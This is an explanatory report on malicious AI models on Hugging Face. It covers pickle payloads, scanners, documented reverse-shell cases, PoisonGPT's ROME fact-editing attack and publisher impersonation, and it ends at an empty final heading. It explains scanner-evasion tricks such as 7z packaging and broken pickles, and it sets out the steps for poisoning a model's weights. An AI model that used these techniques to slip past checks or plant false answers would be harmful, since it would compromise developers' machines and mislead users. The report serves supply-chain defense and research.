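# Tracing Exposure After Malicious Models Are Removed from Hugging Face

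## How models are shared through Hugging Face and how a file can carry malicious code

The company Hugging Face runs the largest public site, or hub, for sharing AI models. Developers use it to publish models and to download ones that others have trained, which saves them the cost of training their own. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on the hub on February 28, 2026. The analyst firm theCUBE Research put the number at 2.96 million by August. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users for 2025.

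Anyone with an account can upload a model to Hugging Face, and researchers have found uploaded files that run an attacker's code as soon as someone loads the model. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that such files have collected details of the victim's system, stolen login credentials or opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can give commands to the victim's computer. Hugging Face has removed harmful repositories after researchers reported them, but people who downloaded the files earlier may still have them.

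### From upload to memory

A repository is a named folder on the hub that holds one model's files and their history. Its name gives the owner and then the model. In EleutherAI/gpt-j-6b, for example, EleutherAI is a research group and gpt-j-6b is a language model. The owner can be one person's account or an organization. Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Repositories* describes how an uploader picks an owner and a name, chooses whether the repository is public, and adds files through a browser or from the command line. The weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, take up most of the space. The repository usually also has a configuration file that describes the model's structure, and many uploaders add a text page, called the model card, to explain what the model is for.

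Each time the owner saves changes, the hub records a commit, a snapshot of the files at that moment. It tracks commits with Git, a system for managing versions of code. Git identifies every commit by a 40-character code, the commit hash, as Brown University's *Git Overview* explains. A developer who requests a repository by name alone normally gets the latest commit, so the same request can return different files in March and in May. Users can also copy a repository within the hub through a menu option on its page, which Hugging Face says is nearly instant.

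Developers usually fetch a model with a Python library, often Hugging Face's own Transformers. Given one line of code that names the repository, the library downloads the files the model needs and stores them in the local cache, a folder on the developer's disk. It can later load them from there instead of downloading them again. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* lists other programs that use the same cache layout, including vLLM and llama.cpp, two popular tools for running language models. One program may therefore load a file that another downloaded. Some companies also place an internal mirror between their developers and the hub. This server fetches each file once and then supplies its stored copy.

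A file hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, usually with the SHA-256 algorithm. In practice, two files with the same hash have the same contents, whatever their names or folders, and changing a single byte changes the hash. When someone copies a weights file to another disk, the copy does not include the commit hash, but anyone who has the copy can compute its file hash.

In the last step, loading, the library opens the weights file and builds the model in the computer's memory. The file's format determines whether loading can run code.

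### Pickle

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, the most common library for building models, uses it by default to save weights. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a pickle file as "a stack of instructions", which Python carries out in order while it loads the file.

Python keeps a stack of values as it works through the file's instructions. Most instructions do routine work, such as putting a number or a piece of text on the stack or gathering several values into a list. Others name a function, which Python imports and puts on the stack. The REDUCE instruction takes a function and its inputs off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back. At the final instruction, STOP, Python returns the object on top of the stack, which in this case is the loaded model.

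A model file can call functions because some of the model's objects are too complex to store as plain numbers and text. The program that saves the model instead records which function will rebuild each of these objects and what inputs the function needs. The format doesn't limit which functions a file can name, so an attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands, and Python will call it when it reaches that point in the file. This happens before the model has finished loading, when the developer has no model to inspect yet. The remaining instructions can then build a model that works normally, so a successful load doesn't show that the file was harmless.

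A pickle file can refer only to functions that already exist on the machine. Hugging Face points out in the same guide that this offers little protection, because Python has built-in functions that run any code given to them as text.

PyTorch's own defense, the weights-only unpickler, refuses any function outside a short approved list and has been the default since PyTorch 2.6. Kellas and colleagues checked that list against 1,426 popular repositories that offered their models only as pickles, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one model that the unpickler would reject. The maintainers of some libraries switch the protection off, as the developers of flair, a text-analysis library, did to keep their models loading. Whether a pickle could run its code on a particular computer therefore depends on the file, the PyTorch version, and the library that called PyTorch.

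File names also do not reliably show whether a file contains a pickle. PyTorch normally wraps the pickle in a ZIP archive, and files with several extensions can hold either pickles or something else. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,266 files with suspicious extensions for which the hub showed no valid scan result. Of these, 685 were pickles, 580 were not, and one was inaccessible.

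### Safetensors

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as an alternative that cannot run code. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) describes the file layout. The size of the header comes first, then the header, which is text listing each group of numbers by name and type, and then the numbers themselves. The format has no instruction for calling a function. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the software that reads and writes these files, as described in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. By April 2026 safetensors was the default format for distributing models on the hub, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

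Pickle is still used, though estimates of how common it is differ widely. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and 21% offered only pickle. Qin and colleagues applied nearly the same threshold but considered only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Of those 10,023 repositories, 929 (9.3%) used pickle.

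Kellas and colleagues counted popular repositories of every age, and Qin and colleagues counted only new ones, so the gap between their figures does not show that pickle's share of the hub fell by four fifths in a year. More likely, most publishers of new models have moved to other formats while many older repositories still contain pickle files. Some of the new pickle files are very popular. Qin and colleagues found one from OpenAI with 7.2 million downloads a month.

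Many repositories offer the same model as both a pickle and a safetensors file. As of March 2025, these repositories had 1.7 billion monthly downloads, compared with more than 400 million for repositories with only pickles. The loading program may load the safetensors file and never open the pickle, so a record of a download from one of these repositories doesn't by itself show that the pickle ran.

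### Scripts beside the weights

Some models need their own code. For example, a researcher who invents a new kind of layer has to supply the Python script that defines it, because the standard libraries do not include it yet. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found such scripts in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. These repositories include those of prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1. Uploaders created a few dozen of them a month in late 2022 and 4,898 in April 2025, the peak month.

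Transformers runs these scripts only if the developer agrees, usually by adding trust_remote_code=True to the line that loads the model. The script can then do anything that other programs started by the developer can do, such as read files, open network connections and install software. Storing the weights as safetensors does not prevent this, because the malicious code would be in a separate file.

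*Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026), a CERT/CC vulnerability note from September, reports that one function in versions 4.49.0 through 5.8.1 of the library saved a repository's script to a cache folder before asking for consent and left it there if the developer declined. The library still did not run the script without permission, but CERT/CC warned that a later load of a trusted model might pick up the leftover file. A script in that folder therefore shows an investigator that the library fetched it, but not that it ran.

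### Altered weights

An attacker can also change a model's weights, without adding code, so that the model gives false answers on a chosen subject and ordinary answers on everything else. PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration, worked this way. The altered file is valid, can be in the safetensors format, and calls no functions, so a scanner that searches for code won't detect the change. The harm occurs when someone relies on a false answer.

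In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe. Some were flagged for a related threat, hidden changes to the model's architecture that produce manipulated output when a particular trigger appears in the input. A scanner can look for such a change because it adds something to the model's structure, whereas edited weights are only different numbers in the same places. Someone who has the hash of the genuine file can immediately tell that an edited copy differs. Without that hash, the main way to detect the edit is to test the model's output, and the tester would have to ask about the right subject.

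### How Hugging Face scans uploads

Hugging Face scans pickle files with Picklescan, which reads the instructions in a file without running them. It collects the names of the functions the file would import and compares them with lists of safe and dangerous functions. The hub shows the imports beside the file and highlights any that look suspicious.

Judging by names leads to both false alarms and missed attacks. False alarms occur because a harmless model may need a function that an attacker could also use. Qin and colleagues ran Picklescan on 706 harmless files, and it flagged 177 of them, about 25%. The hub had shown no valid scan result for all but 21 of the 706, so the rate across the whole hub may well be different. Those 21 were the only files in the survey that the hub had labeled unsafe, and the researchers judged them all harmless. Picklescan also misses attacks, for example when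 it cannot read a file properly. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* describes two malicious models that Picklescan missed for this reason. Hugging Face later removed the models and improved the tool.

Picklescan is only one of the checks. Hugging Face's current documentation lists five:

- a malware scan of every file at each commit, for which Hugging Face uses the antivirus program ClamAV (in an updated version from Cisco, under a partnership between the two companies)
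- the pickle scan
- a scan for secrets, such as passwords and access keys that an uploader has left in a file by mistake
- Guardian, a scanner from Protect AI that looks for attacks in pickles and in other formats, including that of the Keras library
- a scanner from the software company JFrog, which analyzes any code it finds inside a model file and tries to tell malicious code from harmless code

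Hugging Face runs malware and pickle scans on all model repositories and publishes the reports on each model's page, according to its *Dell Enterprise Hub supply chain security*. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that users see a warning if a file looks unsafe and that the company advises the owner to delete it. The malware scan does not lead to automatic removal. A file with no label may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. Hugging Face writes that its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that users remain responsible for checking what they load.

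Scanners check scripts less well than model files. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, Picklescan and two similar tools on the repositories with custom code, and the tools flagged nothing in the parts that would run during loading. The researchers do not treat this as proof that the scripts were clean, because these tools mainly search model files for hidden payloads and do not analyze the code of a whole repository.

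All of these checks take place on the hub, and a removal affects only the hub. By the time Hugging Face disables a repository, its files may be in local caches, on company mirrors, in duplicates under other owners' names and in models that someone else has trained further. Nguyen and colleagues searched open-source projects for the names of 16,977 flagged models and found 3,757 (22.1%) in at least one project. They also found 419 models that others had made by training flagged ones further. Some flagged models may not be malicious, and a model's name can appear in a program even if nobody downloaded the file. The search also could not cover companies' private code, where many of the most important copies would be.

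## Model files that ran code when loaded: the cases of 2024 and 2025

Two security companies published widely reported cases of Hugging Face models that ran hidden code when someone loaded them. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, from February 2024, covers about 100 models, and ReversingLabs described two more in February 2025. Both companies analyzed files and explained what the code did, but neither said how many people had downloaded the files or named a victim.

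### JFrog's scan of early 2024

JFrog built a system that scanned every new model on the hub several times a day. By February 28, 2024, when Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users' machines* (2024) reported the findings, the system had found roughly 100 models with a malicious payload, hidden code that acts without the user's knowledge. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, 95% of them were PyTorch models and the rest used TensorFlow Keras, another library for building models. About 20% opened a reverse shell.

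JFrog wrote that it had excluded false positives and counted only models with "real, harmful payloads", but it wrote in the same post that most of the "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers or bug bounty hunters to show that they could run code. One of these opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog later told Ars Technica by email that 10 of the models were "truly malicious" because they compromised the user's security, according to TNN Support's repost of the article, *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*. The larger figure therefore includes demonstrations, and the smaller one is JFrog's estimate of the dangerous files. JFrog's post doesn't list the 10 or explain how they relate to the roughly 20 models that opened a reverse shell.

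The post's main example is baller423/goober2, a PyTorch model from a new user. JFrog's scanner flagged it, and the researchers recovered its code with Fickling, a tool that turns a pickle's instructions back into readable Python. On Windows the code started PowerShell, and on other systems a standard command shell. It then connected the shell to port 4242 at the IP address 210.117.212.93. Anyone listening there could have run commands with the permissions of the person who loaded the model.

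The repository was gone by the time JFrog published. The company did not say who had deleted it or when, how long it had been available, or how often people had downloaded it. The IP address belonged to KREONET, a South Korean research network, so JFrog thought researchers might be involved.

Soon after goober2 disappeared, JFrog found the same code in other repositories, with different addresses. One repository, star23/baller13, was still available when JFrog published its post. Its code connected to a data center, and its model card included a warning not to download it. Hugging Face blocked another model from the same account, star23/baller8, after users reported it several times as dangerous. JFrog concluded that these users were victims of the model, but they may instead have reported it after reading the code or seeing a scanner's warning.

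To find out what the people behind the models wanted, JFrog set up a honeypot, a decoy computer with no link to any sensitive network. The researchers put fake passwords and typical data science programs on it and set it up to record every command. The decoy connected to the attacker's server, which showed that the backdoor worked, but no commands came and the connection broke off after a day. The operator's intent therefore remains unclear. The operator may have been a researcher with no interest in the machine, or an attacker who recognized the decoy or never looked at it.

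Two academic groups found what appears to be the same family of files. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) identified ten malicious models from star23. Their reverse shells connected to addresses in several countries, including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, and the researchers suggest that the uploader was using proxy servers to hide. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) identified nine files that shared one reverse-shell program and differed only in the address and port. The program printed there matches, almost line for line, the one that Zhao and colleagues print for star23/baller10. The three groups probably counted some of the same files, so their totals can't simply be added together.

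According to the Ars Technica article, Hugging Face had detected none of the models JFrog flagged. But Casey and colleagues looked up one of their nine files on the hub and found that Hugging Face had marked it for using exec, a function that runs text as code. JFrog pointed out that such a mark did not prevent downloads.

### The nullifAI models

ReversingLabs found its two models when its commercial scanner flagged pickles that could run code, start other programs and open network connections. The repositories were glockr1/ballr7 and a second one, owned by who-r-u0000, with a long row of zeros as its repository name. Both contained a reverse shell that adapted to the victim's operating system, much like the one in goober2. ReversingLabs lists a single address for the pair, 107.173.7.141. The company named the method nullifAI because it got around the hub's protections. Picklescan missed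 both models because it could not read the files properly.

ReversingLabs reported the models on January 20, 2025, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. Help Net Security estimated from screenshots of the repositories that the models had been on the hub for more than eight months. ReversingLabs gives no download figures and mentions no victims, but it published the repository names, the network address and four file hashes, which use the older SHA-1 algorithm. JFrog's post on goober2 had given names and addresses but no hashes, so someone with a renamed copy of that file would have had less to compare it with.

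The files were compressed in the 7z format instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP, and PyTorch's loading function, torch.load(), can't open 7z files. A developer who tried to load either model in the usual way would have gotten an error, and the hidden code would not have run. To run it, someone would have had to unpack the archive and then load the pickle inside it separately.

Even then, no model would have loaded, because the pickle broke off shortly after the malicious code. To test the effect of such a break, ReversingLabs took a harmless, working pickle that wrote a text file to disk and inserted one faulty instruction just before its end. Python stopped with an error at the fault, but it had already written the text file. A user could easily have assumed the download was damaged and moved on, with the reverse shell already open.

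Ordinary users were therefore in less danger than eight months of availability suggests. The repositories also did not imitate a popular model, so few people had a reason to download them. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a proof of concept for a new attack method, though it considered the method a real risk.

### Why the totals differ

Published counts of dangerous models on Hugging Face range from about a dozen to tens of thousands, mostly because researchers counted different things. Some counted any file that can run code, whatever the code is for, while others counted only files whose code they judged malicious.

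*Taking Security at Face Value* reports a scan of more than 400,000 models by Protect AI, whose Guardian scanner Hugging Face uses. The company looked for functions that could run arbitrary code when a user loads or runs a model. It found them in 3,354 models, 1,347 of which Hugging Face had not marked as unsafe. A few were clearly suspicious. The code in opendiffusion/sentimentcheck, for example, contacted a web address, downloaded a program and ran it.

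About a year later, the numbers were far larger. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models as of April 1, 2025, an average of almost seven per affected model. By that date, Protect AI had examined 1.41 million repositories and had added new file formats and kinds of threat to its scanner, so the increase since the earlier scan doesn't measure growth in attacks. Protect AI also says it treats arbitrary code execution as unsafe "regardless of intent", since attackers can make harmful code look innocent. The Next Web (2026) nevertheless cited the 352,000 issues right after writing that the problem of malicious models "has scaled".

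JFrog (2025) examined the models that Hugging Face marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and judged more than 96% of them to be false positives. The cause was often getattr, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name and that ordinary machine learning libraries use routinely. More than 28,000 other models had the milder label "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. JFrog worried that users would learn to ignore the label. In a press release, JFrog also reported 25 malicious models that no other scanner had identified.

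JFrog was introducing its own scanner to the hub at the time and had a commercial reason to stress others' mistakes, but academic researchers have found much the same. Zhao and colleagues checked how models used getattr, which made up 3,775 of the risky calls they found in pickles, and saw no malicious use.

Academic groups have mostly tried to establish what the code in each file does. Zhao and colleagues worked on a copy of the hub at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Their program, MalHug, extracted code from models without running it and traced how data moved through it, for instance from a user's stored settings to a network connection. They then reviewed the results by hand. Of the models they confirmed as malicious, 76 were pickles or related formats, and 15 were Keras models with a Lambda layer, which can hold custom Python code. Their classification includes a category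 for proofs of concept. They also uploaded every malicious file they found to GitHub, so copies exist outside the hub even if Hugging Face removes the originals.

Casey and colleagues loaded models in an isolated environment and recorded the system calls they made. Their tool flagged 86 files, of which 72 were harmless. Of the other 14, nine were the reverse shells described above, three opened a web browser and printed a message, one listed the files in a folder, and one printed the word "pwnd!". *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes another method that runs the models. It first records what harmless models do at each stage, such as loading, and then treats any action not in that record as suspect.

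The most recent count is from Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. Their system, ModelShield, loads and runs each model, links its actions to the operation that caused them, and reports the model only if it does something harmful. They scanned models uploaded between March 25 and May 5, 2026, then continued until August 19, checking another 224,164 models and finding 105 more malicious ones.

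| Source | Models examined | Models counted | What qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, first scan | over 400,000 | 3,354 | A function that can run arbitrary code |
| Protect AI, April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 | Any unsafe or suspicious issue, regardless of intent |
| JFrog, February 2024 | not stated | about 100 | A working payload, including researchers' tests |
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 | 91 | Malicious code confirmed by hand, including proofs of concept |
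| Casey and colleagues | 12,973 | 14 | A dangerous or unrequested action during loading |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* | 77,974 | 23 | An action outside normal behavior, later confirmed as malicious |
| Ali and Case, spring 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | A harmful action observed while the model loaded or ran |

About one repository in 27 had a problem in April 2025 by Protect AI's broad definition. In the four academic studies, between about 1 in 900 and 1 in 7,800 models were malicious. These shares differ partly because the studies covered different sets of models. Zhao and colleagues examined what was on the hub in July 2024, and 133,058 of their repositories contained no model. Ali and Case looked only at new uploads, so they could catch files that might have disappeared within days.

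Ali and Case also compared detection methods on a single set of 10,000 models. Four scanners that read files without executing them flagged 565 models in total, of which the researchers confirmed eight as malicious after checking by hand. ModelShield found only five of the eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their code could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing more. ModelShield runs on Linux, so it also misses code written for Windows. The table's count of 41 models is therefore probably too low. A count based on the file-reading scanners would have been about 70 times too high.

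Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog count of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million, four times JFrog's total from early 2024. Without the criteria behind the newer count, it is unclear whether attacks increased or detection improved.

### Tests or attacks

Several signs suggest that researchers uploaded many of these files to try out a technique. Some model cards from star23 said the model was for research use, and goober2 connected to a research network. In two of the files that opened a browser, Casey and colleagues found a comment in which the programmer joked about being "extra sneaky" and cleaning up afterward. Researchers can also earn money by reporting vulnerabilities in model files to huntr, Protect AI's bug bounty program. Protect AI says huntr had received more than 200 such reports by April 2025.

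JFrog's researchers uploaded a model of this kind, MustEr/m3e_biased, which got past Hugging Face's scan and simulated an attack. In 2025 JFrog presented another model from the MustEr account as an example of a threat that other scanners had underrated. The model only opened the Windows calculator. JFrog argued, correctly, that an attacker could replace the calculator with malware, but the example shows how a security company's demonstration can be counted by others as a malicious model.

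JFrog did not think this explanation excused goober2. Researchers usually have their code do something harmless, such as contact a server they control or open a web page. JFrog argued that goober2's uploader broke a basic rule of security research by publishing a working exploit that connected to a real address. Help Net Security likewise said the nullifAI models would have opened a user's machine to interference no matter who had made them.

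This objection holds for anyone who loaded one of the files. The code gave control to whoever was listening at the address, and the victim could not know who that was or whether someone else would later take over the address. A warning on the model card helps only people who read the page. A program that downloads a model by name does not display the card, and Protect AI found that such a program did not pass on Hugging Face's security warnings either.

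The uploader's purpose matters when estimating how many people are attacking users through the hub, and counting only uploads meant to cause harm gives much smaller numbers. Ali and Case found 146 malicious models on Hugging Face between March and August 2026 and described only four as real-world malware. One of the others ran a command that just creates an empty file.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), an advisory from March, gives some details missing from the reports of 2024 and 2025. It describes LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model, whose configuration file identified it as a version of the language model Qwen2. Such a model would have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but the weights file was only 10.2 kilobytes and contained a reverse shell. The repository had been online for three days and had 108 downloads when Ali and Case found it on March 30. The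 hub's scanners had either reported no issue or not finished. Hugging Face removed the repository within two days. Nobody has reported how many of the downloads led to someone loading the file, or whether the shell ever connected from a victim's machine.

The uploader had changed the repository 12 times over two days, which the advisory attributes to an attacker refining the code. The changes are equally consistent with someone trying out a published trick. Other researchers had already described the same packaging as a way to get past scanners, and the owner's name included the word "Testing".

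A repository's name is weak evidence of whether it is safe or malicious. In May 2026 Ali reported cgruzicka/test-lora-weights, another of the four. When loaded, it sent outside servers details of the computer, the list of user accounts and the environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but according to *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026), anyone could still download it when Ali reported it.

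## Uploads that impersonated known publishers, from PoisonGPT to a fake OpenAI release

The nullifAI uploads contained a reverse shell but did not imitate another publisher's model. Other uploaders have used the names of trusted publishers. An upload can also have a false identity without containing anything harmful. For example, someone who reposts a company's model unchanged under a misspelling of the company's name misleads users about its source, but the model works normally. If the upload also contains something harmful, the familiar name gives people a reason to download it.

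Typosquatting is registering a name that resembles a known one, and name squatting is registering the known name itself before its rightful owner does. Both are familiar from PyPI, the main site for sharing Python packages, where names have a single level, such as requests. Hugging Face's names are hierarchical, as *TypoSmart* (2025) points out, so an impersonator can copy a model's name exactly and change only the owner. Owner names are unique, so the impersonator can't take the real one while the publisher holds it.

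### PoisonGPT

In July 2023 the company Mithril Security impersonated EleutherAI on Hugging Face to show that people could not tell where a model came from. *PoisonGPT*, by Daniel Huynh and Jade Hardouin, describes how they edited EleutherAI's GPT-J-6B to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the edited model as EleuterAI/gpt-j-6B, leaving out the "h" in the publisher's name.

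Huynh and Hardouin imagined a school that uses the model in a chatbot for history lessons. A student who asks who first landed on the moon gets the wrong name, but the model answers other questions normally, so neither the student nor the school has an obvious reason to suspect it.

They made the edit with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), an existing research method with public code. They gave ROME a sentence to complete ("The ... was"), a subject ("first man who landed on the moon") and the new ending ("Yuri Gagarin").

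### How ROME changes one fact

Meng and colleagues introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) as a tool for studying how language models store facts. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, each containing a block called the MLP that multiplies them by large matrices of weights. According to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), Meng and colleagues found that the MLPs in the early and middle layers are involved in recalling facts.

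ROME treats one of these matrices, W, as a memory. The vector that goes in, called the key, represents a subject such as the first man on the moon. The vector that comes out carries what the model associates with that subject. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies the method to another type of language model, describes the steps:

1. Run the model on the subject and record the key k that enters W at the subject's last token.
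2. Find an output vector, here called t, that would lead the model to give the new answer. ROME does this by gradient descent, which means adjusting the vector in small steps until the answer changes.
3. Change W so that k now produces t.

The last step adds a matrix built from only two vectors, u and v:

W' = W + uvᵀ

Each entry of uvᵀ is one number from u multiplied by one number from v. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank one, because all its rows are multiples of the same vector. For any input x, the edited matrix gives

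W'x = Wx + u(v·x)

The term v·x is a single number that measures how closely x lines up with v. If it is near zero, the output hardly changes. To move the output for the key k from Wk to t, ROME sets u to (t − Wk) / (v·k). It computes v so that the edit changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

In GPT-J-6B, a matrix of this kind holds about 67 million of the model's 6 billion weights. The edit slightly alters most of the weights in that matrix and leaves the rest of the model as it was.

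A ROME edit changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues report that a model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits. PoisonGPT might therefore name Gagarin when asked who first walked on the moon, yet answer correctly when asked what Neil Armstrong did. Someone who asked only the second question could miss the false fact.

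### Why ordinary tests miss the edit

Huynh and Hardouin ran the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark that tests how well a model recognizes toxic statements about groups of people. The two models' accuracy differed by only 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin concluded that any model hub that accepted the original based on such a test would also have accepted the edited model.

That conclusion is sound, but the test provides little evidence of how precise the edit was. ToxiGen doesn't cover the moon landing, and Huynh and Hardouin report no other benchmark. These results don't establish their claim that the model stays accurate on everything except the target question.

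A benchmark of general knowledge would probably not have revealed the edit either, because it combines many answers into one score. If one question in 10,000 concerned the moon landing, the false answer would lower the score by only 0.01 percentage points.

### The removal and the second copy

Hugging Face disabled the EleuterAI repository after Mithril Security announced what it had done. By then people had downloaded the model more than 40 times, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). Huynh told Vice that the downloaders probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it. He thought it very unlikely that anyone had left out the "h" by accident and used the model unknowingly. Neither he nor Vice gave evidence of who the downloaders were.

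A warning on the fake page stated that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. It did not mention the false answer, so a visitor could have read the warning and still not known what was wrong with the model.

Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, told Vice that "intentionally deceptive content" broke the company's rules. She agreed that the origin of models was an important problem, but called Mithril's framing an advertisement. Mithril was about to launch AICert, a tool meant to prove which data and code had produced a model. Huynh said Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face before the upload but had not mentioned its plan.

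Mithril also published the edited model, with the harmful content intact, under its own name as mithril-security/gpt-j-6B, and its post directs readers there to test it. Mithril Security's page on the hub lists that repository as last updated on July 2, 2023. Hugging Face disabled EleuterAI/gpt-j-6B but left this copy online, so the removal did not end the model's distribution. The difference in treatment suggests that Hugging Face objected mainly to the impersonation, although its statement to Vice did not distinguish between the false name and the false answer.

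### Employees who joined a false organization

An impersonator can also collect models from the company whose name is on the account. Adrian Wood, a security researcher who tests companies' defenses by attacking them, presented this method at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, in *You sound confused, anyways - thanks for the jewels*, and described it in more detail in *Red teaming with ML models* (2023). Wood had registered Hugging Face organization accounts in the names of companies that had none, to make malicious models look more credible. Engineers from those companies soon began asking to join the accounts, apparently believing that their employers ran them. Wood wrote that this happened repeatedly, with different companies.

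As administrator, Wood could read and change any model that a member uploaded to the organization, including private ones. An attacker in that position doesn't have to persuade employees to try an unfamiliar model, because they already use and trust their own models. In a later post, *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, Wood reported admitting the people who asked to join and letting them upload, and said that some created repositories. An administrator could also invite employees by email, and the invitation looked official because it came from Hugging Face.

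MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, lists the episode as case AML.CS0027 and classifies it as an exercise. Its account combines what Wood did with what an attacker could have done next. MITRE states that employees uploaded private models and that Wood uploaded a manipulated one, but it describes the theft of a company's models only as a possibility. Wood's posts support the claim that employees joined and created repositories, but they do not name a company whose model Wood replaced.

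Wood wrote that one organization detected an early version of the malicious code in its machine learning systems. The investigator thought the activity might be a normal part of training a model, and the organization did not pursue it. Wood does not say whether that code came through a false organization account.

To distinguish real organizations from false ones, Hugging Face gave a verified label to organizations that showed they controlled a web domain. But *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that only 199 of 6,243 organizations, or 3.19%, had the label. A missing label was therefore weak evidence of fraud, because most genuine organizations lacked one too. Wood saw no sign that it affected people's behavior.

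Wood proposed that Hugging Face require anyone registering an organization to have an email address at that organization's domain, and that invitations show which user sent them. Wood also suggested comparing new names with popular ones by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other, which is one for EleuterAI and EleutherAI.

Measuring edit distance or checking the spelling would not help against an attacker who obtains a publisher's exact name. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how someone can register the name of a publisher that has deleted its account and then recreate its old repositories. Programs that request the model by name alone will download the attacker's files.

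### The reported 23andMe model

While scanning more than 500,000 models, Protect AI found organization accounts on Hugging Face that used the names of Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson, T-Mobile and the genetic testing company 23andMe. Protect AI wrote in *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* that several of these accounts hosted malicious code, but did not say whether the 23andMe account was one of them.

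OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands Of Malicious Files To Hugging Face Repository*, a summary of a 2024 Forbes article, describes a model falsely presented as 23andMe's. Protect AI's chief executive, Ian Swanson, told Forbes that people had downloaded it thousands of times before anyone noticed. Hidden code in the model searched for passwords to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, which a thief could use to run computers at the victim's expense. Hugging Face deleted the model after learning of the risk.

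Protect AI's own post supports the claim that a fake 23andMe account existed, but every detail about the model comes from the head of a company that sells protection against such files. Neither source gives the repository's full name or a file hash, and Hugging Face did not discuss the model in its comments to Forbes. The story is plausible, but an organization that feared it had downloaded the file would have had almost no information to help it check.

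Protect AI published details of two other impersonating uploads. The repository alshaya/mobilenet impersonated Alshaya Group, a multinational retailer. Its pickle file copied the user's environment variables and sent them to an outside server, and Hugging Face's scan had shown no warning. The repository facebook-llama/custom_code imitated Meta's official account, meta-llama. Three Python scripts in it contacted webhook.site, a service that records incoming web requests, when someone used the model with trust_remote_code enabled.

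Here, too, the uploader may have been testing a technique. Protect AI says only that the scripts in facebook-llama/custom_code sent requests, which is also how a researcher would confirm that code had run. In *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, Wood reports recognizing some of their own code in published articles about malicious models, but doesn't name the articles. Wood also guesses that many of the malicious uploads then on Hugging Face came from bug bounty hunters and professional testers.

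### How common lookalike names are

In 2025, researchers at Beijing University of Technology and Huazhong University of Science and Technology published the first large study of such names on Hugging Face. They compared the names of 1,020,755 models with those of the 100 most downloaded models, and the names of 219,812 datasets with those of the top 100 trending datasets. They also examined 127,011 organizations.

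| Type | Examined | Lookalikes found | Share of lookalikes that raised concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% had suspicious and harmful characteristics |
| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2% showed signs of deliberate impersonation, based on a sample |
| Organizations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% showed explicit malicious intent |

The percentages work out to roughly 160 models and 15 organizations, so most lookalike names were not attached to anything the researchers judged harmful. That is unsurprising for models, because people who retrain or convert a popular model usually keep part of its name to show where it came from.

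Unlike the model percentage, the dataset percentage measures intent to impersonate, and a dataset can be made to look like someone else's without containing anything dangerous. The study also could not count all impersonation among models, since it looked only for names resembling the 100 most popular. It would have missed an imitation of a less popular model, or of one released the week before. The researchers reported everything suspicious to Hugging Face.

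### The fake OpenAI release

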